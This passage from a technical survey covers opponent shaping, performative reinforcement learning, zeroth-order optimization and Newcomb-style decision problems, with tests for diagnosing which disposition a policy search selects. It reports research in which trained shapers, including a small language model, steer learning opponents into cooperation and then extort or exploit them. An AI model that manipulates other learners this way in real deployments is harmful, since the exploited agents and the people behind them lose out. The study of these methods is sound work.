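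Balaguer and colleagues used two optimizers for step 4. The first differentiates through the participant's whole course of learning, which requires access to the participant's inner workings. The second is an evolution strategy that uses only returns. For each update, it ran 256 inner loops, each with a mechanism perturbed at a noise scale of 1. It then weighted the perturbations by raw returns. Over 10,000 updates, participants took a total of 128 million learning steps.

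They tested both versions on 12 repeated games in which two players each have two actions. A policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In 11 of the games, the trained mechanism did as well as the best of several standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did significantly better than all of them. The evolution strategy produced the same pattern of results without access to the participants' learning rule.

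The second test was a game about sharing resources. Four participants receive unequal endowments and contribute part of them to a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6. The mechanism divides the pool, with the objective of maximising the group's total welfare. It outperformed four fixed rules, including equal shares and shares proportional to contributions, both with artificial participants and with people. The human experiment involved 236 groups, each of which played ten rounds per mechanism. When people dropped out, random actions replaced theirs. The analysis excluded these replacements, which made up 39% of all responses. Only the differentiable version was used in this game, so the human result supports the nested loops but provides little evidence about evolution strategies.

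### Shapers that change their policy

The mechanism in *The Good Shepherd* keeps one policy while the participant learns, so it commits to that policy. Opponent shaping is the wider practice of steering how another agent learns, and it does not require a fixed policy. An early method, LOLA, predicts the opponent's next learning step and differentiates through it. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) does not need this differentiation. Its shaper plays a meta-game in which each move is a choice of policy for the next episode. The opponent updates its policy between episodes, and the shaper's score is its total return over 100 such updates.

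For the matrix games, they trained the shaper with both a genetic algorithm and PPO, a policy-gradient method, and reported the better result in each case. The genetic algorithm used 2,048 candidates, a noise scale of 2 and one elite. The table shows each optimizer's results separately for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The naive learner treats its opponent as fixed. M-MAML learns a good starting policy and then follows the gradient.

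| Opponent | Genetic algorithm: shaper, opponent | PPO: shaper, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.745, −1.69 | −0.51, −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 | −1.03, −1.02 |
| M-MAML | −0.67, −1.86 | −0.84, −1.52 |
| Another shaper | No result | −1.01, −1.01 |

The claim to be the first method that exploits LOLA depends on evolutionary search, because PPO only reached a cooperative draw with LOLA. PPO did better than evolutionary search against the naive learner and in matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Only PPO was used for shapers that play each other and for the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and collect coins.

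High returns here do not indicate a commitment. Against the naive learner, the shaper first played tit-for-tat until its opponent cooperated, then alternated between extortion and defection. The opponent earned less than it would have from mutual defection. Lu and colleagues explain that a gradient learner needs more than one step to find its best response, so the shaper has time to profit from the behaviour it has taught.

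The results for Chicken show that committing first can help or hurt an agent. Two drivers head towards each other, and each gets −100 if they crash. After a single update, LOLA usually drove straight on, so the shaper had to swerve and scored −0.94. When the shaper could also choose its opening policy, it scored 0.5. Two LOLA agents, each trying to force the other to yield, averaged about −86.

### Longer games and language models

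Evolutionary search has its clearest advantage in long games. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents collect resources before they interact. Lu and colleagues' shaper earned 15.5 per episode when trained with an evolution strategy and 7.4 when trained with PPO. Two naive learners earned 5.6 each. A simpler shaper, SHAPER, which uses one network that remembers earlier episodes, earned 22.4, and its opponent earned 21.5. The gap between the evolution strategy and PPO fits the earlier point that an evolution strategy's noise does not grow with episode length.

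Khan and colleagues also found a limit to fixed policies. In matching pennies, a Good Shepherd mechanism earned 0 because any regularity in its play gives the opponent something to exploit. SHAPER earned 0.9 by tracking what its opponent was learning. When the opponent stopped learning after two episodes, SHAPER switched to exploiting the policy the opponent had settled on. In the Coin Game, some shapers won by taking every coin before a new opponent could reach one. The opponent then learned nothing, so a high return was not evidence of shaping.

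Adding more shapers does not always help the group. *Leading the Pack* (2023) used evolution strategies to train several shapers at once and found that welfare in a many-player prisoner's dilemma was highest when about a third of the players were shapers.

Several recent results come from gradient methods. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter language model. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model earned 3.96 per round and its learning opponent earned 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners earned 1 each. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, shaping raised each player's payoff from 1.30 to 3.96. The tests used one small model, two-action games and single-token replies, so they don't show what shapers could do through conversation.

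Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without an explicit shaper. Their agents played half their games against other learners and half against random fixed strategies, and had to work out from play which kind they faced. This made them adapt within an episode, which left them open to extortion. When two such agents tried to extort each other, both became more cooperative. When the agents were told who their opponent was, the same training led to mutual defection, so a small change in what the follower knows can reverse the outcome.

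*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes another gradient method, Advantage Alignment, which adds the effect on the other players to an ordinary policy gradient. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a method closer to commitment. A leader that knows something about the follower's learning rule can explore to infer the follower's payoffs, then commit to a policy that exploits them.

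In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a rule that changes the agent's policy after each match. They added Gaussian noise to the changes and credited each change with the returns of all later matches, which include the effects of the opponent's response. When the shaper (the agent using this rule) played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in only 16.4%. Against a copy of itself, the shaper cooperated in 93.4% of rounds.

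As a control, Lee and colleagues froze the shaper at its final policy and repeated the runs. The opponent, a naive learner, then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation must have come from the shaper's sequence of policies rather than the final one alone. The same control can distinguish a commitment from a temporary inducement in any search where the follower learns.

### Useful dispositions and rational acts

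Some philosophers deny that a high return makes the act itself rational. In "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981), David Lewis answered the taunt that two-boxers end up poor. He argued that the predictor reserves the million for people who will choose irrationally, so a two-boxer never had the chance to take it. A search in such an environment finds whichever disposition the predictor rewards, and a predictor could reward any disposition.

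Parfit made a related point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). When a robber threatens a man's family, the man might take a drug that makes him irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. Likewise, a policy that refuses blackmail may be the best one, but if a blackmailer misjudges it and makes a threat anyway, refusing loses 1,000, whereas paying would have lost only 100.

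David Gauthier defended the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition to keep agreements, then acting on it is rational too, even when doing so disadvantages the agent at the time. The two sides disagree about whether to judge an act by its own consequences or by those of the disposition behind it.

A designer can often leave that question open, because the designer sets the parameters before the predictor reads them. Even causal decision theory then recommends building an agent that pays the driver. Oesterheld notes that the theory we would want to build into an AI may differ from the right theory for ourselves, because causal and evidential decision theory both recommend that an agent modify itself to follow a slightly different theory. He also observes that reinforcement learning usually chooses policies, since the value of an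 action depends on what the agent will do later. Some authors conclude that decision theory should also be about policies, but he leaves that question aside.

The designer's argument depends on when the designer chooses. Someone who trains a policy for counterfactual mugging after the coin has come up tails can only lose 100 by making it pay. The average gain of 4,950 exists because whoever set up the search chose to include both heads and tails in the evaluations.

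## Limiting the number of policy evaluations

A search can need thousands or even millions of policy evaluations. Each one may take a fraction of a second in a simulation, but if the predictor is a market or a group of users, the experimenter has to release every altered policy and wait for the environment to respond before recording a return. *Partially Informed Stochastic Optimization via Zeroth-Order Residual Tracking* (Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi, 2026) gives the example of a lender who learns how applicants adapt to a credit-scoring rule only by using it.

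### The cost of a probe

The methods below estimate slopes from pairs of altered policies, or probes, such as θ + h and θ − h. In an ordinary environment, the experimenter can often run both probes on the same random outcomes, so that most of the luck cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. Chayti and colleagues point out that two deployed probes cannot share outcomes in this way, because each produces its own environment. If a single return has variance V and the experimenter averages n returns for each probe, the estimated slope has variance

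V / (2nh²).

Halving the step h therefore quadruples the number of returns needed.

In the running example at θ = 0, the true slope is 1.25. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that slope takes about 3,800 pairs of single plays with h = 0.5 and about 100,000 with h = 0.1. The smaller step gains very little accuracy, since it only reduces the curvature error from 0.025 to 0.001.

When the predictor is simulated, the experimenter can give both probes the same two random numbers, one for the agent's action and one for the predictor's draw. The two plays then differ only when a random number falls between the two one-boxing probabilities. At h = 0.1, this method needs about a tenth as many pairs.

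### Zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe

The zeroth-order method of Chen and Huang works directly on the action probabilities instead of on the parameters of a network. Let d be the number of probabilities that can vary freely, which is the number of states times one less than the number of actions. A random change to the probabilities would usually break the rule that they sum to 1 in each state. Chen and Huang therefore draw a random direction, subtract its average within each state and rescale the result to length 1. With N such directions u₁, …, u_N, they estimate the slope as

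g = (d / 2Nδ) · Σ [V(π + δuᵢ) − V(π − δuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where δ is the probe radius and V(π) is now the value of policy π in the environment that has responded to π.

The running example has one free probability, so the only directions are towards one-boxing and towards two-boxing. Without any bonus for randomness, the estimate is +2.5 for one-boxing and −2.5 for two-boxing. The difference between the two entries is 5, which is how much the return increases per unit of p.

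Chen and Huang prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the error of this estimate is at most of the order

e/δ + log(N/η)/√N + δ,

where e is the largest error in any single evaluation. The first term grows as the probes move closer together, because the same evaluation error then has a larger effect on the slope. The second falls as the number of directions rises, and the third comes from the curvature of the value between the two probes. A smaller radius helps only if the evaluations become more accurate at the same time.

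The method then takes a Frank-Wolfe step, which moves the policy part of the way towards a target policy at a corner of the permitted region. In each state, the target gives as much probability as possible to the action with the highest estimated slope. Every other action keeps a small minimum probability, which leaves room to probe in both directions. If the minimum is 0.01 and the step covers a tenth of the distance, a policy at p = 0.5 moves to p = 0.549.

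In the proof, the search comes within ε of the best value using a radius proportional to ε and an evaluation error proportional to ε². It takes about ε⁻² steps with about ε⁻² directions per step, so it needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by about 16.

This count assumes that each evaluation gives an accurate value, which a single play does not. If the experimenter averages independent plays, reducing the error to ε² takes about ε⁻⁴ plays per evaluation. The total number of plays then grows as ε⁻⁸, so halving ε multiplies it by about 256.

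### When the bonus outweighs the response

The proof guarantees a stationary policy, one that no small change improves. Such a policy is also performatively optimal if the weight λ on the bonus for randomness is large enough for the bonus to dominate the environment's response. Chen and Huang give an explicit formula for this condition. To apply it to the running example, we divide the payoffs by 15 so that they lie between 0 and 1, as the proof requires, and ignore future rounds, which is the most favourable case. The condition is then λ ≥ 3.77.

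The guarantee holds for Newcomb's problem only when the bonus is so large that the payoffs have little effect on which policy is best. With λ = 3.77, the policy that maximises the return plus the bonus one-boxes only 52% of the time.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, the return is a straight line in p and the bonus is a curve with a single peak, so their sum has a single peak for any positive λ. With λ = 0.05, the best policy one-boxes about 99.9% of the time, and no other policy is stationary. In problems with several peaks, Chen and Huang still bound the distance from the best value, but their bound grows with the number of states and how far the condition is from holding.

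Chen and Huang compared their zeroth-order method with repeated retraining in a simulation with five states and four actions. The reward for an action equalled the probability with which the policy chose it, which favoured committing to a single action. Transitions also depended on the policy. Both methods started from the uniform policy, and they were tested with and without a bonus that favours an even mixture of actions. Repeated retraining stayed at the uniform policy, which is performatively stable because all four actions give a reward of ¼ under it and the bonus favours keeping the mixture even. The zeroth-order method improved the value both with and without the bonus.

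Without the bonus, committing to one action in each state can raise the discounted value from the uniform policy's 5 to 20. But the method used about 800,000 evaluations (1,000 directions in each of 401 iterations) to adjust 15 free probabilities. The program computed each value from the known environment, so the evaluations had no sampling noise.

The simulation also falls outside the optimality guarantee, so it doesn't test the theorem, though it is good evidence that retraining can get stuck. By symmetry, the uniform policy is both stable and a stationary point of the full objective, and it would have been the best policy if the bonus had dominated the response. The zeroth-order method could leave the uniform policy because a Frank-Wolfe step covers a fixed fraction of the distance to its target, however small the estimated slopes are.

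### Modelling the environment's response

Neither two-point estimates nor ordinary evolution strategies use the score-function gradient, although the experimenter can estimate it from runs of the current policy without deploying any probes. In the running example, the full slope again splits into the score-function gradient and the environment's response:

+5p(1 − p) = −5p(1 − p) + 10p(1 − p).

Only the response requires either a model of the environment or evaluations of altered policies.

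The performative policy gradient of Basu and colleagues uses a model. Their theorem adds two terms to the ordinary policy gradient, one for how the policy changes the transition probabilities and one for how it changes the rewards. In the running example, the predictor raises the average reward of each action by 10 for each unit of p, so the reward term is 10p(1 − p), and adding it gives the correct slope.

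Suppose the next state in the transition term is the contents of the box, which is full with probability p. The derivative of the state's log-probability is 1 − p for a full box and −p for an empty one, which averages to zero. The theorem's formula multiplies this derivative by the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The advantage does not depend on which next state occurs, so the product also averages to zero and the response contributes nothing.

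The weight has to reflect what follows from each next state. Using 10 for a full box and 0 for an empty one gives the correct value, p · 10 · (1 − p). Basu and colleagues' proposed algorithm can recover this term because it estimates the advantage from the return that followed, which depends on the next state.

An inaccurate model can reverse the result. If the designer assumes that the chance of a full box rises by k for each unit of p, the calculated slope is (10k − 5)p(1 − p). A designer who underestimates the predictor's response by more than half will therefore train the agent to two-box.

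The convergence guarantee is also weak. Basu and colleagues prove that the gap to the best value shrinks to a fixed remainder that further training does not remove. In the family of environments they analyse in most detail, rewards lie between −R and R. The remainder there is R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which is half the range of possible values. In their more general analysis, the remainder is small if the environment responds only weakly to the policy.

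The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Basu and colleagues used a gridworld from Mandal and colleagues, in which a second agent adjusts smoothly to the first agent's policy. Over 20 random seeds, their performative policy gradient raised the return from about 0 to about 18 in 1,000 iterations, or to about 11 with a bonus for randomness. Repeated retraining settled almost immediately near 0, and a variant that reuses data from earlier deployments did not improve noticeably either. Unlike the performative policy gradient, neither retraining method had a model of the second agent's response.

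### Tracking the response without a model

Chayti and colleagues estimate the response part from returns alone. Their method keeps a running estimate m of that part, which starts at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Deploy the current policy θ and estimate the score-function gradient g from its runs.
2. Draw a random direction u, deploy θ + hu and θ − hu, and divide the difference between their returns by 2h. This gives the measured slope along u.
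3. Calculate the slope along u that g + m predicts, and subtract it from the measured slope.
4. Add β times this discrepancy, multiplied by u, to m, where β is a small positive number.
5. Move θ in the direction of the updated m plus a running average of the estimates g.

Suppose we hold the running example at θ = 0, with β = 0.2 and exact measurements. The score-function gradient is −1.25 and the true response part is +2.5.

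| Update | Predicted slope | Measured slope | m after the update | g + m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | +1.25 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.75 | +1.25 | 0.90 | −0.35 |
| 3 | −0.35 | +1.25 | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.03 | +1.25 | 1.48 | +0.23 |

For the first three updates, the combined direction still points towards two-boxing, because m does not yet outweigh the score-function part. With 1,000 parameters and the β that the analysis recommends, this phase would last about 700 updates. The proof also requires a small learning rate, which limits how far the policy moves in that time. An experimenter who uses a larger rate can keep the policy fixed until m has settled.

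Predicting the slope before correcting m reduces the noise from random directions. A fresh estimate from a single direction has a squared error of about d times the squared length of the response part, and this error is as large late in training as at the start. The tracking method's error depends on how far m is from the response part, so it shrinks as m improves.

β has to be small in a policy with many parameters. For directions drawn evenly from a sphere, the tracking error shrinks only if β is below 2/d, and it shrinks fastest at 1/d. Chayti and colleagues checked the equivalent prediction on a pricing problem with ten parameters. The best setting they tried, β = 0.08, was the closest on their grid to the predicted optimum. When β was above the predicted limit, the loss first fell and then rose.

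Splitting the gradient does not help in Newcomb's problem itself. A search that doesn't use the score-function gradient has to estimate 5p(1 − p), but the tracking method has to estimate 10p(1 − p), which changes twice as fast. The ideal weight on g here would be −1, but the method allows only positive weights. With the original payoffs, the two quantities differ by only about 0.1%, so the choice of method hardly matters.

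The split is more useful when most of the policy's task has nothing to do with the predictor. For example, a driving policy has to steer and brake well however other drivers respond to it. Those skills can be trained efficiently with ordinary policy gradients, so the probes are needed only to measure how other drivers respond. In a credit-scoring test where applicants adapted their reported features, Chayti and colleagues' methods classified 69.0 to 69.7% of cases correctly when applicants responded most strongly. With the same number of samples, a two-point search that didn't use the known part of the gradient classified 44.1% correctly.

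### How the cost grows with dimension and accuracy

Chayti and colleagues bound the number of function evaluations needed to reduce the typical length of the gradient to ε. The bound grows as d²ε⁻⁶ if the gradient changes at a bounded rate, and as d²ε⁻⁵ if the curvature does too. Doubling the number of parameters, d, therefore quadruples the bound, and halving ε multiplies it by 64 in the first case and 32 in the second.

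A short calculation shows where the first rate comes from. Curvature between the two probes causes an error of about h√d, so h must be about ε/√d. The noise in the measured slope is proportional to 1/h², and multiplying by a random direction adds a factor of d. The running average reduces this noise by a factor of β, which gives the requirement

βd/h² ≈ ε², so β ≈ ε⁴/d².

The learning rate can be at most proportional to β, so the search needs about 1/(βε²) updates, or d²ε⁻⁶. If the curvature changes at a bounded rate, the error between probes falls to about h²d. The experimenter can then use a larger h, which reduces the number of updates by a factor of 1/ε. If the two probes could share random outcomes, the noise would not grow as h shrinks, and the search would need only dε⁻⁴ updates.

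Hikima and Takeda had already reached the same two rates by averaging many directions before each update. According to Chayti and colleagues, that method's guarantee requires at least 81 directions per parameter. With 30 parameters, one update would use at least 4,860 evaluations, almost all of the 5,000 in Hikima and Takeda's experiments. The tracking method updates after every direction, but it still needs many updates to learn the response in every dimension.

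These worst-case rates are little help in planning a search over billions of parameters, where d² alone exceeds 10¹⁸. Successful searches on language models rely on most directions in parameter space having little effect on the return. If the number of deployments must be kept small, the experimenter can freeze most of the network and search over a small set of parameters that affects the disposition being studied.

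### Deployments and observations

One deployment can supply many observations. A company that releases a pricing policy for a week sees thousands of purchases, and the environment has to adjust only once. Chayti and colleagues therefore count deployments separately from observed returns. Their method deploys three policies per update, the current one and two probes, no matter how many times the experimenter observes each.

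More observations per probe reduce the noise, so β can be larger and the search needs fewer updates. The table gives the leading growth rates and an example for d = 10 and ε = 0.1 that ignores all constants.

| Observations per probe | Deployments | Returns observed | Example: deployments, returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | d²ε⁻⁶ | d²ε⁻⁶ | 100 million, 100 million |
| As many as possible without raising the total | d²ε⁻² | d²ε⁻⁶ | 10,000, 100 million |
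| Enough to reach the largest β the analysis allows | dε⁻² | d³ε⁻⁶ | 1,000, 1 billion |

Moving from the first row to the second cuts deployments by a factor of ε⁻⁴ without increasing the number of returns. Moving to the third row cuts deployments by another factor of d but multiplies the number of returns by d. Chayti and colleagues suspect that a tighter proof would remove this increase in returns.

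How many times to play each policy before replacing it depends on the predictor. A program that reads a file of parameters can respond to a new policy almost immediately, so the number of plays is the main thing to limit. If the predictor is a population that takes weeks to adjust, each new policy adds weeks to the experiment, so the experimenter should observe each one many times before replacing it. A method that averages many directions per update still needs many deployments, because each direction requires two new policies.

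### Results in the gridworld

Chayti and colleagues tested their method on an 8 × 8 gridworld of the same kind, using 20 random seeds, and compared the return after a given number of runs. Among the methods without a model of the response, the two versions of residual tracking improved fastest at first. A zeroth-order method that also uses the known part of the gradient closed some of the gap later. The remaining zeroth-order methods and the ordinary policy gradient did worse.

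The performative policy gradient learned even faster, but Chayti and colleagues gave it exact advantages and the exact derivatives of the environment's response. Its lead shows how much an accurate model helps when one is available.

The residual-tracking methods also took larger policy steps than the ordinary policy gradient. Chayti and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the methods' advantage, although they tuned each method's step size separately. Neither they nor Basu and colleagues tested a predictor with a threshold or a problem known to have the opposing slopes of Newcomb's problem.

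### When the response is not smooth

All the guarantees above assume that small policy changes cause small, gradually varying changes in the environment. A threshold predictor violates this assumption. On either side of the threshold, the response part is zero, so residual tracking learns m ≈ 0 and follows the score-function gradient towards two-boxing. If two probes fall on opposite sides, the measured slope is about 1000/(2h) in thousands of dollars, which grows without limit as the probes move closer together.

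A follower in a game can also cause problems by switching abruptly from one reply to another, and Chayti and colleagues note that the equilibrium of several followers need not change smoothly with the leader's decision. The agent can also create a jump, even when the predictor responds smoothly. For example, a language model that always chooses its most probable token can switch from taking one box to taking two after a tiny change in its parameters. Sampling from the model's probabilities removes that jump.

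Error in the predictor's reading smooths the threshold, but if the error is small, the search may still need too many evaluations. If the predictor reads the log-odds with a Gaussian error of standard deviation τ, the slope of the return can change at a rate of up to about 242/τ². The leading term in Chayti and colleagues' bound on evaluations depends on the cube of this rate, so halving τ can multiply the bound by 64.

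An evolution strategy with a fixed noise scale avoids this problem because it optimizes a smoothed return. A zeroth-order method can optimize the same smoothed return if the experimenter keeps the spread of the probes fixed instead of shrinking it for greater accuracy.

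## Checking which disposition was selected and why

A policy's return does not show which disposition earned it. In the running example, a policy that always takes one box earns 10, but one that always takes both boxes also averages 10 if a mistaken predictor fills the opaque box half the time. A final policy that takes one box may do so only because the search started there and barely moved. Five tests can distinguish these cases.

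### Measure the choices

The experimenter runs the final policy in the real decision, with the inputs and sampling settings it will have in use, and records how often it one-boxes. After an evolution strategy, the experimenter tests the policy at the centre of the search distribution. The experimenter can read a small network's probability of one-boxing directly, but must sample a language model repeatedly if it reasons before answering, because its choice depends on the text it writes first. With 400 samples, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. If the policy never two-boxes in 300 samples, it probably two-boxes less than 1% of the time.

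The experimenter then measures the same probability in the situation the predictor observes. If the policy one-boxes there but not in the real decision, the prediction is based on a proxy for the policy's behavior in the real decision.

Asking a language model which decision theory it favours can't replace this test, because the answer can depend on how the question is worded. The 2026 post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, to defect against copies of itself in prisoner's dilemmas. Before training, the model never agreed that cooperating in such a game was irrational. Afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether the internet forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it still never said yes, and its reasoning tended to conclude that cooperation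 was rational.

### Freeze the prediction

The experimenter repeats the search with the same settings, but gives all candidates in a generation the same box contents. One-boxing then gives up the second box's reward and gains nothing, so the search should move towards two-boxing. If the original search selected one-boxing and the repeat does not, the predictor's response to the candidates caused the original result. If both select one-boxing, something else in the environment rewards it, or the search is barely changing the policy.

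The frozen search should start near p = 0.5, because selection is weak near the extremes. With a learning rate of 0.1 and exact slopes, p falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 27 updates but takes about 220 to fall from 0.99 to 0.5. A policy that starts as a firm one-boxer could therefore still be one-boxing at the end of a short run, which could be mistaken for one-boxing that does not depend on the predictor.

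The contents of the box also need to be frozen, not just the probability that it is full. With the original payoffs, if a separate random draw fills the box with probability ½ in each evaluation, the returns have a standard deviation of about $500,000, which hides the $1,000 difference that the frozen search has to detect.

### Compare matched policies

The experimenter makes two copies of the final policy, then raises the log-odds of one-boxing in one and lowers them in the other, changing nothing else. Each copy gets its own predictor, which must read that altered copy rather than the original.

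The comparison needs fresh evaluations because the winners' scores recorded during the search tend to be too high. Suppose 100 identical candidates one-box half the time and each plays ten times. Their true average is 7.5, but the luckiest will typically average about 12, which is higher than any policy's expected score in the running example.

Copies with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 have expected returns of 9.5 and 5.5, a gap that reaches three standard errors after 13 plays each. For p = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the gap takes about 1,000 plays each to reach two standard errors. The experimenter should still test a close pair as well as a distant one, using the distant pair to check whether one-boxing raises the return and the close pair to check whether a search that makes small changes could detect the advantage.

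Two variations help to locate a fault:

- Putting the copies into a full generation shows whether they still get separate predictions. If the one-boxer wins when each copy has its own predictor but loses inside the generation, the candidates share a response.
- Changing only the real choice, while leaving behaviour in the predictor's test alone, shows whether the predictor can tell the difference. If two-boxing in the real decision raises the return, it cannot.

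### Compare the two slopes

At one setting of the parameters, the experimenter estimates the finite-difference slope from the returns of altered policies and the score-function slope from the actions of the unaltered policy. Only the finite-difference slope includes the predictor's response. In the running example, with slopes taken with respect to the log-odds, the weight on the candidate's own policy is

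w = (finite-difference slope − score-function slope) / 10p(1 − p).

| Finite-difference slope | Score-function slope | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | The predictor responds to each candidate strongly enough to make one-boxing pay |
| Negative, but closer to zero | Negative | The predictor responds to each candidate too weakly |
| Negative | Negative and equal | The candidates share a response, or the threshold is out of range |
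| Positive | Positive and equal | The prediction follows the action itself, or one-boxing pays without a predictor |

A bonus for randomness can create a false difference between the two slope estimates if it enters only one of them. In their proofs, Chen and Huang keep these effects separate by giving the value function separate inputs for the policy that acts, the policy that determines the bonus, and the environment's transitions and rewards. An experimenter can keep the bonus out of the comparison by estimating both slopes from rewards alone.

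### Repeat the search

A single run can succeed or fail by chance, so the experimenter repeats the search with different starting points, noise scales and random seeds. If the result depends on the starting point, the return probably has a threshold or more than one peak. If the search selects two-boxing at the original noise scale but one-boxing at a larger one, the original candidates probably did not reach the threshold.

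If the outcome depends only on the seed, the search depends on rare events. For the threshold predictor with σ = 0.7, about a quarter of runs would produce a full box, so five runs would all fail 24% of the time, and eleven would all fail 4% of the time. A few failed runs are therefore weak evidence that a search cannot find one-boxing.

The table gives the pattern for each common fault when one-boxing is the better policy but the search has not selected it.

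| Fault | Results that point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The start is too far from the threshold | A distant matched pair favours one-boxing, but a close pair near the start favours two-boxing. The two slopes are equal and negative. A closer start or larger σ changes the outcome. | Start closer or increase σ |
| The search selects lucky candidates | Matched pairs and the finite-difference slope favour one-boxing, but the search moves away from it. More plays per candidate change the outcome. | Average each candidate's returns before ranking |
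| The population shares a response | The one-boxer wins with its own predictor and loses inside a generation. Freezing the prediction changes nothing. The result is the same for all starts and noise scales. | Give each candidate its own predictor |
| The predictor reads a proxy | The policy one-boxes in the predictor's test but not in the real decision. More plays do not help. | Make the test and the real decision identical to the policy |

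A high return can also be a sign of a proxy. If the box is full with probability p, no policy in the running example averages more than 10, whereas a policy that fools the predictor completely earns 15. But a threshold predictor allows returns of up to about 12.5 even without a proxy, so the experimenter has to check the choices before attributing a high return to one.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose that, in the running example, an evolution strategy that uses raw returns starts at p = 0.5 and ends at p = 0.1. The predictor's forecasts have been accurate for the population as a whole, so the experimenter expected one-boxing.

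1. **Choices.** The final policy one-boxes in 40 of 400 real decisions and in 41 of 400 of the predictor's tests. The standard error of each frequency is 1.5 percentage points, so there is no sign of a proxy.
2. **Frozen prediction.** A search with frozen boxes also ends near p = 0.1. The predictor's response therefore had little or no effect on selection.
3. **Matched policies.** With its own predictor, a copy that always one-boxes earns 10 and a copy that always two-boxes earns 5. Inside a generation with an average p of 0.5, the one-boxer averages about 5 and the two-boxer about 10. After 50 plays each, the standard error of this gap is 1.
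4. **Slopes.** At p = 0.5, probes half a unit either side in log-odds give a finite-difference slope of about −1.2 inside a generation and +1.2 with separate predictors. With 400 pairs of plays, the standard error is about 0.4. The score-function slope is −1.25 in both cases, so w is about 0 inside the generation.
5. **Repeats.** Other starting points, noise scales and seeds also lead to two-boxing.

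The candidates share one response from the predictor. A distant threshold would not have reversed the order of the matched copies within the generation, and lucky selection would have left the finite-difference slope positive. Giving each candidate its own predictor should therefore move the search towards one-boxing, and rerunning the search with that change tests the diagnosis.

### Environments with known answers

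The tests are worth trying on small problems with known answers before relying on them for a large model. Bell and colleagues describe several suitable problems. In three of them, the expected return is easy to calculate, where p is the probability of action a and pᵢ is the probability of action i.

| Problem | Expected return | Best policy | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Game against a player with the same policy: both earn 2 for matching on a, 1 for matching on b and 0 otherwise | 2p² + (1 − p)² | Always a | Starting points: a search that follows the slope from below p = ⅓ ends at b |
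| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors against a player with the same policy: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −10 for a loss | −4.5(1 − Σpᵢ²) | Always the same action | Commitment: a fixed action earns 0 and an even mixture −3 |
| Two actions that both lose 100(p − ½)², with 1 extra for a | p − 100(p − ½)² | p = 0.505 | Precision: the only ratifiable policy, always a, earns −24 |

In Bell and colleagues' simulations of loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, value-based learners kept switching between actions. Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that these learners never settle. A search over whole policies should commit to one action, so the game distinguishes the two approaches without using Newcomb's problem.

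Aryal and colleagues published code for a version of Newcomb's problem in which a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 1. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and fills the box with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The expected return works out as

11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

A search that follows expected returns should two-box at α = 0.5 and one-box at α = 0.75. At α = 0.55, every policy earns 5.5, so if a search keeps moving towards one-boxing or towards two-boxing, the search itself is biased. Ranking single plays, for example, would push it towards two-boxing. The code suits whole-policy search because the agent passes its policy to the environment along with each action.

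Aryal and colleagues wrote code to test infra-Bayesian agents, which can keep several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities and judge each policy by its worst case. Their agent chose the best policy at every predictor accuracy they simulated. It also found the best policies in the Coordination Game and both versions of Death in Damascus, some of which require randomizing between actions. In Newcomb's problem, there was no uncertainty for the worst-case rule to handle.

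Their comparisons with Bayesian agents, which average over hypotheses, did not involve a predictor. In four ordinary bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly between two uncertain rewards, Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents behaved identically when they started with the same beliefs. In another bandit, the better option could carry a rare loss of 1,000. When this trap was common, a Bayesian agent that began almost certain it was absent had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When the trap was rare, the infra-Bayesian agent lost a median of 39.6 in reward because of its caution, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent. These results concern caution under uncertainty and are not evidence about how either agent would learn to one-box.

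The study of SARSA by Meyer and colleagues is useful mainly as a control, because its predictor follows the action. Their formulas for the underwater robot's expected payoffs are

- repair: −2,000q − 4,000(1 − q);
- no repair: −3,000q − 1,000(1 − q).

The prediction matches the robot's action with a fixed probability q that depends on neither the action nor the robot's policy. This makes the problem an ordinary two-armed bandit. Both actions average −2,500 at q = 0.75, which is why the learners switched there.

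The same study has a prisoner's dilemma version, in which each robot received either its own payoff or the sum of both payoffs. The learners stopped repairing when they received only their own payoffs and learned to repair when they received the sum. Neither version tests a predictor that reads the policy.

### Direct experiments

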